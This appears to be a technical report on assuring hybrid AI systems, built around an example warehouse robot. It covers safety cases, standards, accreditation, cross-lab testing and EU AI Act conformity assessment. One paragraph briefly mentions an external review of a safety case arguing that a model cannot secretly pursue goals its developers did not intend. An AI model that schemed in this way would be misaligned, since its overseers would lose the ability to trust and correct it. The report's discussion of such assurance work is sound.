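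ETSI has planned a companion specification, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity with the standard. *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British trade association techUK, described it as still in development. The responsible ETSI committee's web page, *TC SAI*, shows a selection of four newer and older documents. The companion is not among them, but this is only weak evidence that it remains unpublished.

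Other ETSI documents only partly fill the gap. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests measures for each provision of the earlier specification that the standard builds on. Its examples are chatbots, fraud detection and language models, and it excludes how to verify conformity. ETSI (2026) also presented a general method for automated, continuing assessment that includes security but is not specific to EN 304 223. Meeting the standard does not settle a maker's legal cybersecurity duties either. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry, links the standard to no EU directive or regulation, and BSI's *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a draft of a different cybersecurity standard. Without a published assessment method, the robot's maker and its assessor have to agree on which attackers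 the testers should imitate, what access they get and how long they may try.

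## Building the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

The warehouse robot's maker now has proofs about the rules, test results for the network, simulations, trials and security findings. Engineers write a safety case to show that these justify putting the robot to work. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application and environment. A claim is a statement that may be true or false, such as "the robot misses at most 1 stop in 10,000". Evidence is a record, such as a test report. In the argument, engineers explain why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting a large claim into smaller ones, and state the assumptions their reasoning depends on.

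### A safety case for the robot

The top claim is that, within its operating domain, the robot fails to stop for at most 1 in 10,000 people standing in its path. It has four branches:

| Branch | Claim | Main evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The controller orders a stop whenever the reported distance is below 1.6 metres or no valid distance arrives, and fails to do so in at most 1 in 100,000 encounters | Solver proof, code tests, failure data for the hardware | The code differs from the model in the proof, or an intruder edits the rules |
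| Network | It misses the person, or overestimates the distance by more than 0.2 metres, in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters | 2,995 independent encounters without such an error | Test images leaked into training, or staff get new uniforms |
| Interface | The distance refers to the nearest part of the body, and the robot brakes within 0.4 seconds at 1.5 metres per second squared, with at most 1 failure in 100,000 encounters | Contract tests, hardware in the loop, braking measurements | The processor slows down in the heat, or the brakes wear |
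| Monitor | When the network fails, the scanner stops the robot at least 92% of the time | 36 network failures, with a scanner stop in each | The staged failures were easier for the scanner than real ones |

Together, these limits allow 10 collisions in 100,000 encounters: 8 in which both the network and the scanner fail, and 1 each from the controller and the brakes.

If the engineers fixed these limits in advance and tested each one at 95% confidence, the top claim also has 95% confidence, because an unsafe robot would have to pass at least one test it should fail to be accepted. This holds only if the branches cover every route to a collision.

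The four claims may not be enough, because none of them covers a robot that stops correctly, then sees only a pair of trousers and drives on. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that component tests, interface contracts and fault injection are each valid within a limited scope, but that none of them alone is enough to extend results about components to a whole run. The safety case therefore needs closed-loop tests to support claims about whole runs, as well as further top-level claims about people who walk and loads that slide off.

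### Why the scores cannot be added up

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim. The solver's proof covers a model of the rules, the statistical test covers the network's failure rate, and simulation covers rare situations. Field data show whether the warehouse still resembles the test sample, but they contain few dangerous situations.

Suppose a report lists scores of 100% for the rules, 99.9% for the network and 92% for scenario coverage. The average is 97.3%, but it is not the probability of any event. Adding another proof about the rules, also scored at 100%, would raise the average without improving the network's ability to detect people.

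Engineers can combine numbers when each is the probability of a defined event and the argument supplies the formula. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, do this for an invented system that recognises stop signs in Germany. In slightly simplified form, their result is

failure rate ≤ (m + e)(1 − d)(1 − s) + s

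Here m is the upper limit that testing sets on the miss rate, e the share of wrong labels in the test data, d the share of misses that a monitor detects, and s the share of uses outside the intended scope. The formula counts every use outside the scope as a failure because no test covers it.

The sign-detection system is allowed to fail at most 2 times in 1,000. To show this with 99.99% confidence on 100,000 test images, it must miss fewer than 149 signs. If 1 in 1,000 labels may be wrong, it must miss fewer than 64. A monitor that detects at least 30% of misses makes the test easier to pass. Estimates of how often the system is used outside its scope usually depend partly on expert judgement, so the result is less precise than it looks.

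Under the formula, the robot's case depends heavily on accurate measurements. If 1 in 1,000 of its test distances were wrong, label errors alone would use up the network's whole allowance, and no number of successful encounters could support the claim. The top claim excludes visitors such as children. If it covered them and they made up 1 in 20,000 encounters, the worst-case assumption would use up half of the permitted collisions.

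### What the safety documents ask for

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report on AI in functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that must act correctly to prevent harm. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. The report sorts AI components into three classes: existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for Class III at publication. It also defines usage levels from A to D, which range from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI that has no influence on one.

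Existing standards still apply to the robot's hand-coded rules. The network is probably Class II at level A1, because its estimate triggers the stop automatically. If the scanner could meet the whole collision limit alone, the maker could argue for level C, which covers AI that affects safety only indirectly. The example classification allows learning during operation only at level D, so a network that kept learning in the warehouse would not fit A1 or C.

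TR 5469 suits hybrids fairly well because it classifies components separately and describes both conventional backup controllers and limits on the outputs of learned components. But its chapter on verification is mostly about models derived from data, and is much less useful to developers of reasoning engines.

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI, and AI used in development. BSI says the series applies to all types of AI unless otherwise specified, and includes details on machine learning. The series is unfinished. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* listing.

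ISO/PAS 8800 applies to road vehicles. ISO's page for *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) lists machine learning as its main subject and marks it for revision. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that engineers use it with ISO 26262, which covers hardware and systematic faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that perform inadequately even when nothing is faulty. The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with a safety argument and requirements for the AI, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), so developers know from the start which evidence they need. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of a full replacement series. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* listing describes general requirements that apply to any type of AI, with later parts for particular methods.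 This structure could better accommodate systems that combine machine learning and rules, but the project has just begun.

UL 4600 is the closest thing to a standard for the safety case itself. It covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It also covers other autonomous systems that move, including some in mining and agriculture. The latest edition listed is the third, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard applies to the whole product, so the safety argument has to cover the rules and the network together.

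AMLAS, published by Hawkins and colleagues in 2021, is a method for building the safety argument for a learned component, from its data to its deployment. According to Kläs and colleagues, it requires developers to show that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and to justify any shortfall. AMLAS is guidance, not a certification standard. The robot's maker could use AMLAS for the network branch and UL 4600 for the whole case, but would still have to write the argument that joins the rules to the network.

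### Which tests to repeat after a change

A safety case can become invalid although nothing has visibly failed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists changes that require an impact analysis, including retraining, recalibrated sensors, new loads and new users. Small changes may need only targeted tests, while a change to the robot's core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the system. For the robot, the analysis might lead to this plan:

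| Change | Repeat | Can usually stand |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Accuracy and robustness tests, joint misses with the scanner, closed-loop runs | Rule proofs, braking measurements |
| Changed rule | Conflict and gap checks, code tests, stopping calculation, closed-loop runs | Network results, if the error limit and the kinds of images stay the same |
| New camera | Network tests on new recordings, delays, interface contract, joint misses, simulator comparison, camera attacks | Rule proofs, the scanner's own tests |
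| Shifted operating domain | Hazard analysis, scenario catalogue, new samples for both sensors, braking on the new floor | Rule proofs, if their assumptions still hold |

After retraining, engineers have to test more than the weakness they meant to fix. TR 5469 warns that training data added to reduce one risk can affect the measures against others. Adding images of kneeling people might help the network recognise them but make its distance estimates worse in low sun.

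A more accurate network can make the robot more dangerous. Suppose retraining halves the network's failure rate to 1 in 2,000, but the scanner misses 20% of the people the network still overlooks. The network and scanner then both fail in 10 of 100,000 encounters, above the limit of 8. The evidence for the monitor branch no longer applies, even though the scanner hasn't changed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends claims that compare each new version with the previous one. For the robot, that comparison has to cover the scanner as well as the network.

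Finding the claims affected by a change is laborious and error-prone when the safety case is informal, according to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025). If the case is formal, a program can trace them. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes reopening the affected claims and recording whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. A program can follow only the dependencies that someone has recorded, so the robot's safety case has to link the monitor's evidence to a particular version of the network.

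### Moving the stop threshold from 1.6 to 1.5 metres

If a manager wants fewer unnecessary stops, the engineers might be asked to lower the threshold from 1.6 to 1.5 metres without retraining the network. The threshold appears in several rules. If the programmer changes only the stopping rule, distances between 1.5 and 1.6 metres trigger no rule, because the driving rule still begins at 1.6. The solver can find this gap immediately. After the programmer fixes it, the engineers test the code at 1.49 and 1.50 metres and store the hash of the new rule file.

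The interface is harder to repair. The robot still needs 1.35 metres to react and brake, which leaves 0.15 metres for errors and clearance instead of 0.25. To keep the clearance of 0.05 metres, the engineers have to cut the permitted overestimate from 0.2 metres to 0.1. An overestimate of 0.2 metres would now make the robot hit the person at about 0.4 metres per second unless the scanner intervened.

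The engineers can check the network against the new limit using the errors they recorded earlier. Suppose 12 of the 2,995 encounters contain an overestimate between 0.1 and 0.2 metres. All 12 now count as failures, though none did under the old limit. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 6.5 in 1,000.

To keep joint failures within 8 in 100,000, the scanner may then miss only about 1.2% of the people in these encounters, instead of 8%. Showing this would take about 240 network failures in which the scanner missed no one, compared with 36 before. Even a scanner that missed 1% would have about a 9% chance of passing this test.

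The existing evidence therefore doesn't support the change. The engineers could instead combine the lower threshold with a lower top speed of 1.42 metres per second. The robot would then need 1.24 metres to stop, which leaves room for the old error limit and clearance. Zheng and colleagues point out that an update that preserves its interface contract may need only local re-assurance. Here, the engineers would repeat the rule checks, the braking measurements and a set of closed-loop runs. They could keep the network's results if they showed that the slower robot captures similar images. Whether the change is a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act is a separate legal question.

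### Monitoring after release

Each important claim needs a measurement that the maker can take while the system is in use. For example, a fleet of 50 robots, each with 20 encounters a day, has 5,000 encounters in a five-day week. If the network misses a person in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the scanner should catch about five people a week whom the network missed. At that rate, ten or more would occur by chance in only about 3% of weeks, so that many would be a good reason to investigate. The log would not show people whom both sensors missed, so the maker also needs bumper switches and reports from staff to find those cases.

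*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes an automotive example, SMIRK, in which Borg and colleagues combined a safety case with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. Other work it reviews links monitoring to certification, so that changed conditions can trigger a new safety evaluation.

The right response depends on what has changed. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, recommends restricting or re-evaluating a system that has drifted. If the system's surroundings have gradually changed instead, it recommends recertifying the system for the new conditions or revising its operating domain, without restricting it. Leaving the robot unrestricted would be risky. If more of its work moves into dark aisles and the network misses more people, staff are in danger during the review, so the robot should slow down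 until the review is finished.

Eide and Holt also require that confirmed failures become mandatory test cases if they led to recertification. These cases show whether an old fault has returned, but they don't replace a fresh random sample.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Engineers writing a safety case start with the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for support. This could encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, the robot's engineers might stage all 36 network failures in bright, open aisles, where the scanner works well. They could truthfully report that the scanner stopped the robot every time, but these tests would provide little evidence that it would stop for a person half hidden by a pallet.

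There is little direct evidence on how often bias causes gaps in safety cases. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the ability to secretly pursue goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers compared the argument with practice in established safety-critical industries and found gaps, including a failure to define when the case would no longer hold. This supports outside review but doesn't show that bias caused the gaps. A better test would be to give several teams the same evidence, ask half of them to argue that the system is safe and the other half to find a route to an accident, and compare what they overlook.

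Until someone runs such a test, it is sensible to have a separate team challenge the safety case. The team could list what would defeat each claim before testing begins, choose the staged failures and see every result, including those from abandoned tests. TR 5469 mentions independent testing teams or organisations as a way to keep test data separate from training data. The team also needs the authority to delay the robot's release, because otherwise the maker can record the team's objections without acting on them.

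## Standards, accreditation and test facilities

Most of the evidence in the warehouse robot's safety case comes from its maker's own tests. A buyer abroad, or an official investigating an accident, needs a reason to trust that evidence. Quality infrastructure, which consists of standards, measurement methods, test laboratories, accreditation and market surveillance, provides one.

### From a blur test to a market authority

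Suppose the maker claims that, with up to 6 pixels of blur, the network misses the person or overestimates the distance by more than 0.2 metres in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. Laboratories need a common measurement method to check this claim. One laboratory might take "6 pixels of blur" to mean a straight smear 6 pixels long, which is what a turning camera produces. Another might apply Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 6 pixels, which spreads each point about three and a half times as widely. The same network could pass in the first and fail in the second. In *AI Certification*, a paper from Germany's accreditation body DAkkS, Kuch and Kirmes write that robustness still lacks an objective measurand, a defined quantity that every laboratory measures in the same way.

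The laboratory also needs reference data, in this case recordings of people at known distances. If the rangefinder used to measure those distances reads 0.06 metres too long, a real overestimate of 0.25 metres appears to be 0.19 metres and passes, although it uses up the robot's whole clearance. ISO 17034 covers producers of reference materials, such as chemical samples of known composition. Kuch and Kirmes suggest that standards bodies may need to develop a similar procedure for AI reference data.

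Even with a good method and good data, an incompetent laboratory can get the wrong result. For example, if a technician halves the size of each image before applying the blur, the blur's effect doubles. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is meant to prevent such mistakes. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, the accreditation body examines a laboratory's staff, methods, equipment, traceability of measurements and validity of results.

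A certification body then checks the laboratory's report and the evidence about the rules, brakes and scanner against the requirements of a certification scheme. Without this step, a buyer would know how the network handles blur but not whether anyone had tested the brakes. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and impartial, because otherwise anyone could sell certificates. International agreements let other countries rely on this check. According to the certification company TRECCERT, Global Accreditation Cooperation has done the work of the two earlier international bodies since January 2026.

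A market surveillance authority checks products already on sale. If a robot hits someone, the authority has to find out which version of the network was running, compare it with the certified one and perhaps have another laboratory repeat the blur test. In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) recommend that providers supply a packaged test environment for this purpose and log the model version. Without such an authority, a maker could replace the network after certification with little risk of being caught.

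CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (TR 17894, 2024) arranges the conformity assessment system in five levels. Level 1 contains the rules for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011. Level 2 covers the competence of the bodies they accredit, level 3 the general rules for activities such as certification, and level 4 the additional rules for a particular field. Level 5 covers the product or organisation and the requirements it has to meet. Kuch and Kirmes consider the general rules sufficient for AI, but they see a lack of certification schemes and technical standards, including test methods and thresholds, for particular kinds of AI.

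### What each kind of assessment covers

ISO/IEC 17000 defines the vocabulary of conformity assessment. Other standards in the series set rules for the bodies that carry it out:

| Activity | Question about the robot | Standard for the assessing body |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | How much does blur change the distance estimate? | ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Inspection | Do the robot and its documents meet the requirements, in an expert's judgement? | ISO/IEC 17020 |
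| Product certification | Does this model of robot meet every requirement of the scheme? | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certification | Does the company have suitable procedures for AI, and follow them? | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI |
| Certification of persons | Does this engineer have the required knowledge? | ISO/IEC 17024 |

Buyers also have to check what an accreditation covers. In June 2026, a Polish laboratory called the ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility gained accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025. According to NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026), it covers security tests for consumer devices connected to the internet. Despite the laboratory's name, this accreditation would not cover its blur test of a neural network.

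In the same month, the US accreditation body ANAB (2026) announced its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, such as robots. The inspection body is NVIDIA's Halos lab, which evaluates systems that other companies build with NVIDIA Halos. ANAB describes these inspections as a foundation for later certification. A buyer might want to know how the lab keeps its judgements separate from NVIDIA's interest in selling the technology.

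Laboratories can be accredited to test a specific AI property once a standard method exists. ISO/IEC 19795-10 describes how to measure whether a biometric system, such as face recognition, works equally well across demographic groups. Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing* reports that one laboratory has gained accreditation for such tests.

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that the robot is robust

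ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to develop or operate AI. An auditor might check that the robot's maker has a procedure for robustness tests, follows it and acts on the results, but does not measure the distance error. The same certificate can therefore cover the maker's work on a robot that stops in time and on one that doesn't.

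The bodies that issue these certificates also need different skills from product certifiers. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) point out that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not establish competence to assess technical systems. The testing company DEKRA makes a similar distinction, describing the testing of an AI system as measuring properties of one specific object, which requires access to the model and its data. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds requirements for auditors of AI management systems that make the audits more reliable but don't make them product tests.

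Kuch and Kirmes nevertheless call these certificates "the only trust anchor available" for complex black-box systems such as deep neural networks. They argue that because assessors cannot predict how such a system will behave, assessors have to examine how the organisation controls its use. CEN-CENELEC reports similar reasoning from medical devices, where assessors used to expect full quality assurance for software because nobody can test software exhaustively.

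This is a good argument for auditing the organisation, but "only" goes too far. A test on 2,995 independent encounters gives direct evidence about the robot's network, even if nobody can explain how it works. The test covers one version of the network in one set of conditions, while the management system determines whether anyone responds when the warehouse introduces new uniforms. Kuch and Kirmes also co-wrote the 2026 paper, which concludes that assessors have to examine both the system and the organisation.

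### When three laboratories tested the same model

In late 2024, government AI safety institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US tested the same language model, Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these results:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
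| School mathematics, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension, F1 score | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

On the mathematics test, all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same examples, but their results differed by 6.5 percentage points. After sharing their code and logs, the institutes found that the gap arose because their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and they set different limits on the length of its reasoning. With a pass mark of 90%, the model would have failed in Singapore because of the test software.

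The reading results differed because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The US team spent more time optimising its instructions and let the model reason before answering. Debugging cannot remove this difference, because the teams measured performance under different conditions. A certification scheme would have to specify whether laboratories should test a system as its users will run it or measure the best performance it can reach.

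A larger exercise found that even one laboratory may not get the same result twice. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office had language-model agents solve cybersecurity tasks. On one benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. Two laboratories that each made a single attempt could therefore disagree about more than half of the tasks without either making a mistake. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

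The test environment and the grading also affected the results. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents encountered faults in the environment in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two language models grading the agents disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases.

These comparisons involved language models, some connected to tools, but no physical robots. Robot tests have further sources of variation, such as lighting, floors and brakes. Laboratories can look for such differences through proficiency testing, in which they all test the same item and compare results. Ideally, they would submit their first results before seeing anyone else's. Sharing code helped the three institutes find their differences, but if every laboratory uses the same faulty program, their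 results will agree and still be wrong.

### Reference data, updates and scarce assessors

Developers can train on public reference data, just as they can on the fixed test sets that Nessler and colleagues reject. Secret data are harder to exploit, but outsiders can't check them for errors. One solution is to use reference data mainly to test the laboratories. Every laboratory would run the same frozen network on the same recordings, and its result should match the known one. Laboratories would still judge new products on fresh samples.

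Laboratories cannot expect identical outputs from every AI system. Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as stability in measured properties and having laboratories report how much their results vary between runs and hardware configurations. This variation matters most when a result is close to the pass limit. One laboratory might measure a largest overestimate of 0.19 metres and pass the robot, while another measures 0.21 metres and fails it. The certification scheme has to specify in advance how to treat such cases.

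Updates can make a certificate outdated before the next test is finished. At one encounter every two minutes, 2,995 encounters take about 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. If the maker releases a new network every month and sends it for testing the same day, customers will use an untested version more than half the time. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to separate what providers can monitor continuously, what needs periodic tests and which changes require formal reassessment. The maker could also hold back each update until the tests are complete, but that would delay repairs for dangerous faults too.

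Experienced assessors are probably scarce, because much of this market is new. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) cites the new market as the reason for setting specific competence criteria for auditors. UKAS, the British accreditation body, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certification after a pilot with BSI. But an auditor of management systems may not be able to find leaked images in a test set or a gap in a rule base.

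### What hybrid systems add

*Evaluation Standards for Conformity Assessment of Trustworthy Cloud-based AI Applications* (Loevenich, 2022), a set of slides for an ISO/IEC workshop, describes how Germany's Federal Office for Information Security wanted to assess hybrid systems. Assessors would start with the risks of the complete product, derive requirements for each component, test the components and combine the results. Loevenich therefore wants test results to be composable. Suppose a robot uses a network to estimate distance and a rule to decide when to stop. Test reports on the network's distance error and on the stopping rule can be combined only if both use distances measured from the same point, such as the front bumper, and cover compatible versions of the two components.

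The certificate should therefore identify the versions of the network, the rule file, the reasoning engine and the interface contract. The map is harder to certify because each warehouse has its own and may change it when builders move a door. The certification body could instead certify the range of permitted maps and the program that checks each new map for conflicts and gaps. A customer could then move a packing table without a new certificate, but would need one to change the stopping threshold.

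Laboratories also need access to the connection between the components. If the maker supplies a sealed robot, testers can count collisions but can't tell whether the robot stopped because the network detected the person or because the scanner intervened. They also can't collect the 36 network failures that the safety case relies on, or send the controller a false distance to check whether the scanner stops the robot.

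Kuch and Kirmes expect assessors to examine knowledge-based systems directly and with some certainty, and deep neural networks indirectly. A hybrid requires both approaches, and at least one assessor has to understand both components well enough to test the interface between them.

### Test facilities in the EU and Germany

The EU and its member states fund four networks of testing and experimentation facilities. According to the European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs)*, updated in September 2026, the networks are agrifoodTEF for farming and food, TEF-Health for health care, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing and CitCom.ai for cities. Each has a budget of 40 to 60 million euros, and the total is more than 220 million. The page lists locations in 16 member states.

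The facilities accept products at technology readiness levels 6 to 8, which run from a prototype demonstrated in a relevant environment to a complete, qualified system. AI-MATTERS covers industrial robotics, so the robot's maker could test the robot there in a realistic production environment. The French national laboratory LNE describes the services as subsidised and says they help small companies prepare for the EU AI Act. A successful trial does not certify the product, but a certification body can rely on the results more easily if the laboratory that produced them is accredited for that test.

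In Germany, the QI-Digital initiative brings together the main institutions of the quality infrastructure. DAkkS's *Digital quality infrastructure* lists them as DAkkS itself, the standards bodies DIN and DKE, the materials institute BAM and the metrology institute PTB. Part of their work is digitising the infrastructure, which is different from learning to test AI. DAkkS's *Digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the international quality infrastructure* reports that their discussion with a Brazilian delegation in April 2026 focused on digital transformation and digital certificates.

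Other German projects deal with AI products directly. *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from the German electrical engineering association VDE, presents a voluntary quality standard and a digital testing portal. Both are for low-risk AI, so they are a poor fit for a robot that can injure people. One of the partners, the AI Quality & Testing Hub, belongs to VDE and the state of Hesse. Industrial Production's *Joachim Bürkle is the new managing director* reports that the hub appointed him in July 2026. Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security* (2026) reports that the government has also decided to create an institute to assess advanced AI models.

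PTB may be best placed to help define a measurand for robustness, since metrology institutes already define measurands for physical quantities. The trade publication Metrology News reports that PTB is combining its AI work in a new competence centre, KI-Met. For the blur test, the centre could help define the disturbance, determine the uncertainty of the reference distances and organise a comparison between laboratories.

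## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The maker of the warehouse robot has to show that it meets the law before selling it in the EU. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A provider has to determine whether its product is an AI system and whether it is high-risk. If it is high-risk, the provider also has to determine which requirements apply, who checks them, what records to keep and which later changes need a new assessment.

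### Is it an AI system?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after release but doesn't have to. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), not every automated decision-making system meets this definition.

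A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people from the definition of an AI system. It includes machine learning and approaches that draw inferences from coded knowledge. The scanner's fixed braking rule is therefore not an AI system by itself. The airport reasoning engine, which infers that a fuel truck closes a runway, probably is one, although it has learned nothing from data. The Commission's guidelines on the definition give early expert systems for medical diagnosis as an example of AI.

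This boundary is hard to defend in small cases. A programmer could rewrite a knowledge base of 20 facts as a list of conditions that produces the same outputs, and the rewritten program might fall outside the Act.

A hybrid with a neural network is easier to classify, because the network makes the combined system an AI system. The requirements still don't fit its knowledge base well. Article 10, as amended by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets quality criteria for training, validation and test data. If a system involves no training, the criteria apply only to its test data. The robot's map and thresholds are neither training data nor test data, so Article 10 doesn't clearly cover them. A provider would have to address an outdated map under the Act's requirements on risk management and accuracy.

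### Is it high-risk?

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, biometric identification and border control. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on lifts, toys, medical devices and machinery. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

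In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other non-safety purposes has no safety function. But a component still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety.

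The second test limits the effect of the narrower definition. For example, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is still a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. An AI system that only adjusts the heating schedule is not one, because its failure would lead to a cold room or a higher bill.

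The robot's network meets both tests. The draft guidelines list a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. Even if the maker called the network a navigation aid, its failure could still injure someone, because the scanner does not detect every person the network misses. A second network that predicts which shelf the staff will need next would not qualify if a wrong prediction only wastes time.

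Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. According to the draft guidelines, choosing this option doesn't change the product's risk class. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that some companies had hoped it would.

### Linked systems count as one

Under the draft EU AI Act guidelines, a provider has to classify several AI systems as one if they jointly have a material influence on a decision about a person, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026). For example, a hiring tool might use one model to extract qualifications from CVs, another to score them, and a hand-written rule to reject every applicant who scores below 60. The guidelines are meant to prevent the provider from arguing that the models only process text and that the rule is not AI. Slaughter and May's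 *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* adds that the requirement also covers connected AI agents if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

Most of the summaries describe combinations of AI systems, but Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, refers to "components" that jointly influence a decision. This broader wording would include the hand-written cutoff in a hybrid system. Including it makes more sense, because raising the cutoff from 60 to 80 could reject many more applicants without any change to the models.

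The European Commission's high-risk guidelines are still a draft. The Commission's page presents the version of 19 May, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned adoption date. The Commission has to update the definition of a safety component, because the draft quotes the old one. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

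### What Article 15 requires

High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users and human oversight. Article 15 also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life.

The provider has to state in the instructions the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 15 applies to the AI system as a whole, so the provider of a hybrid should not report only the network's performance. For example, a warehouse manager can't make much use of a distance error of 0.2 metres without knowing the stopping threshold.

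For robustness, the system has to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible measures, and the robot's scanner is one such measure. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider also has to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for further learning.

For cybersecurity, the article lists data poisoning, tampering with models, manipulated inputs and attacks on confidentiality, which mainly target learned components. An intruder's edits to a rule file fall under the more general duty to resist unauthorised attempts to change a system's use, outputs or performance.

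Systems that meet certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements, also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that the product's declaration of conformity covers the Article 15 requirements. A provider should therefore check that the declaration covers attacks that don't involve breaking into the software, such as a printed pattern that hides a person from a camera.

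### Who carries out the assessment

The procedure depends on why the system is high-risk:

| System | Who assesses it | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III biometrics | The provider, if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
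| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and toys | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added | 2 August 2028 |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as machinery and aircraft | Whoever the product law requires | Set through the product law; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, and confirms that its design process matches them. The company that sells the hiring tool could therefore put it on the market without an outside body examining it.

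Under Section A, for example, a lift manufacturer might use a network to detect obstacles in the doorway and a reasoning engine to decide when the doors may close. The notified body that assesses the lift must also assess the AI requirements and the quality management system. Some other product laws offer a procedure that does not involve an outside body. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use that procedure only by following harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

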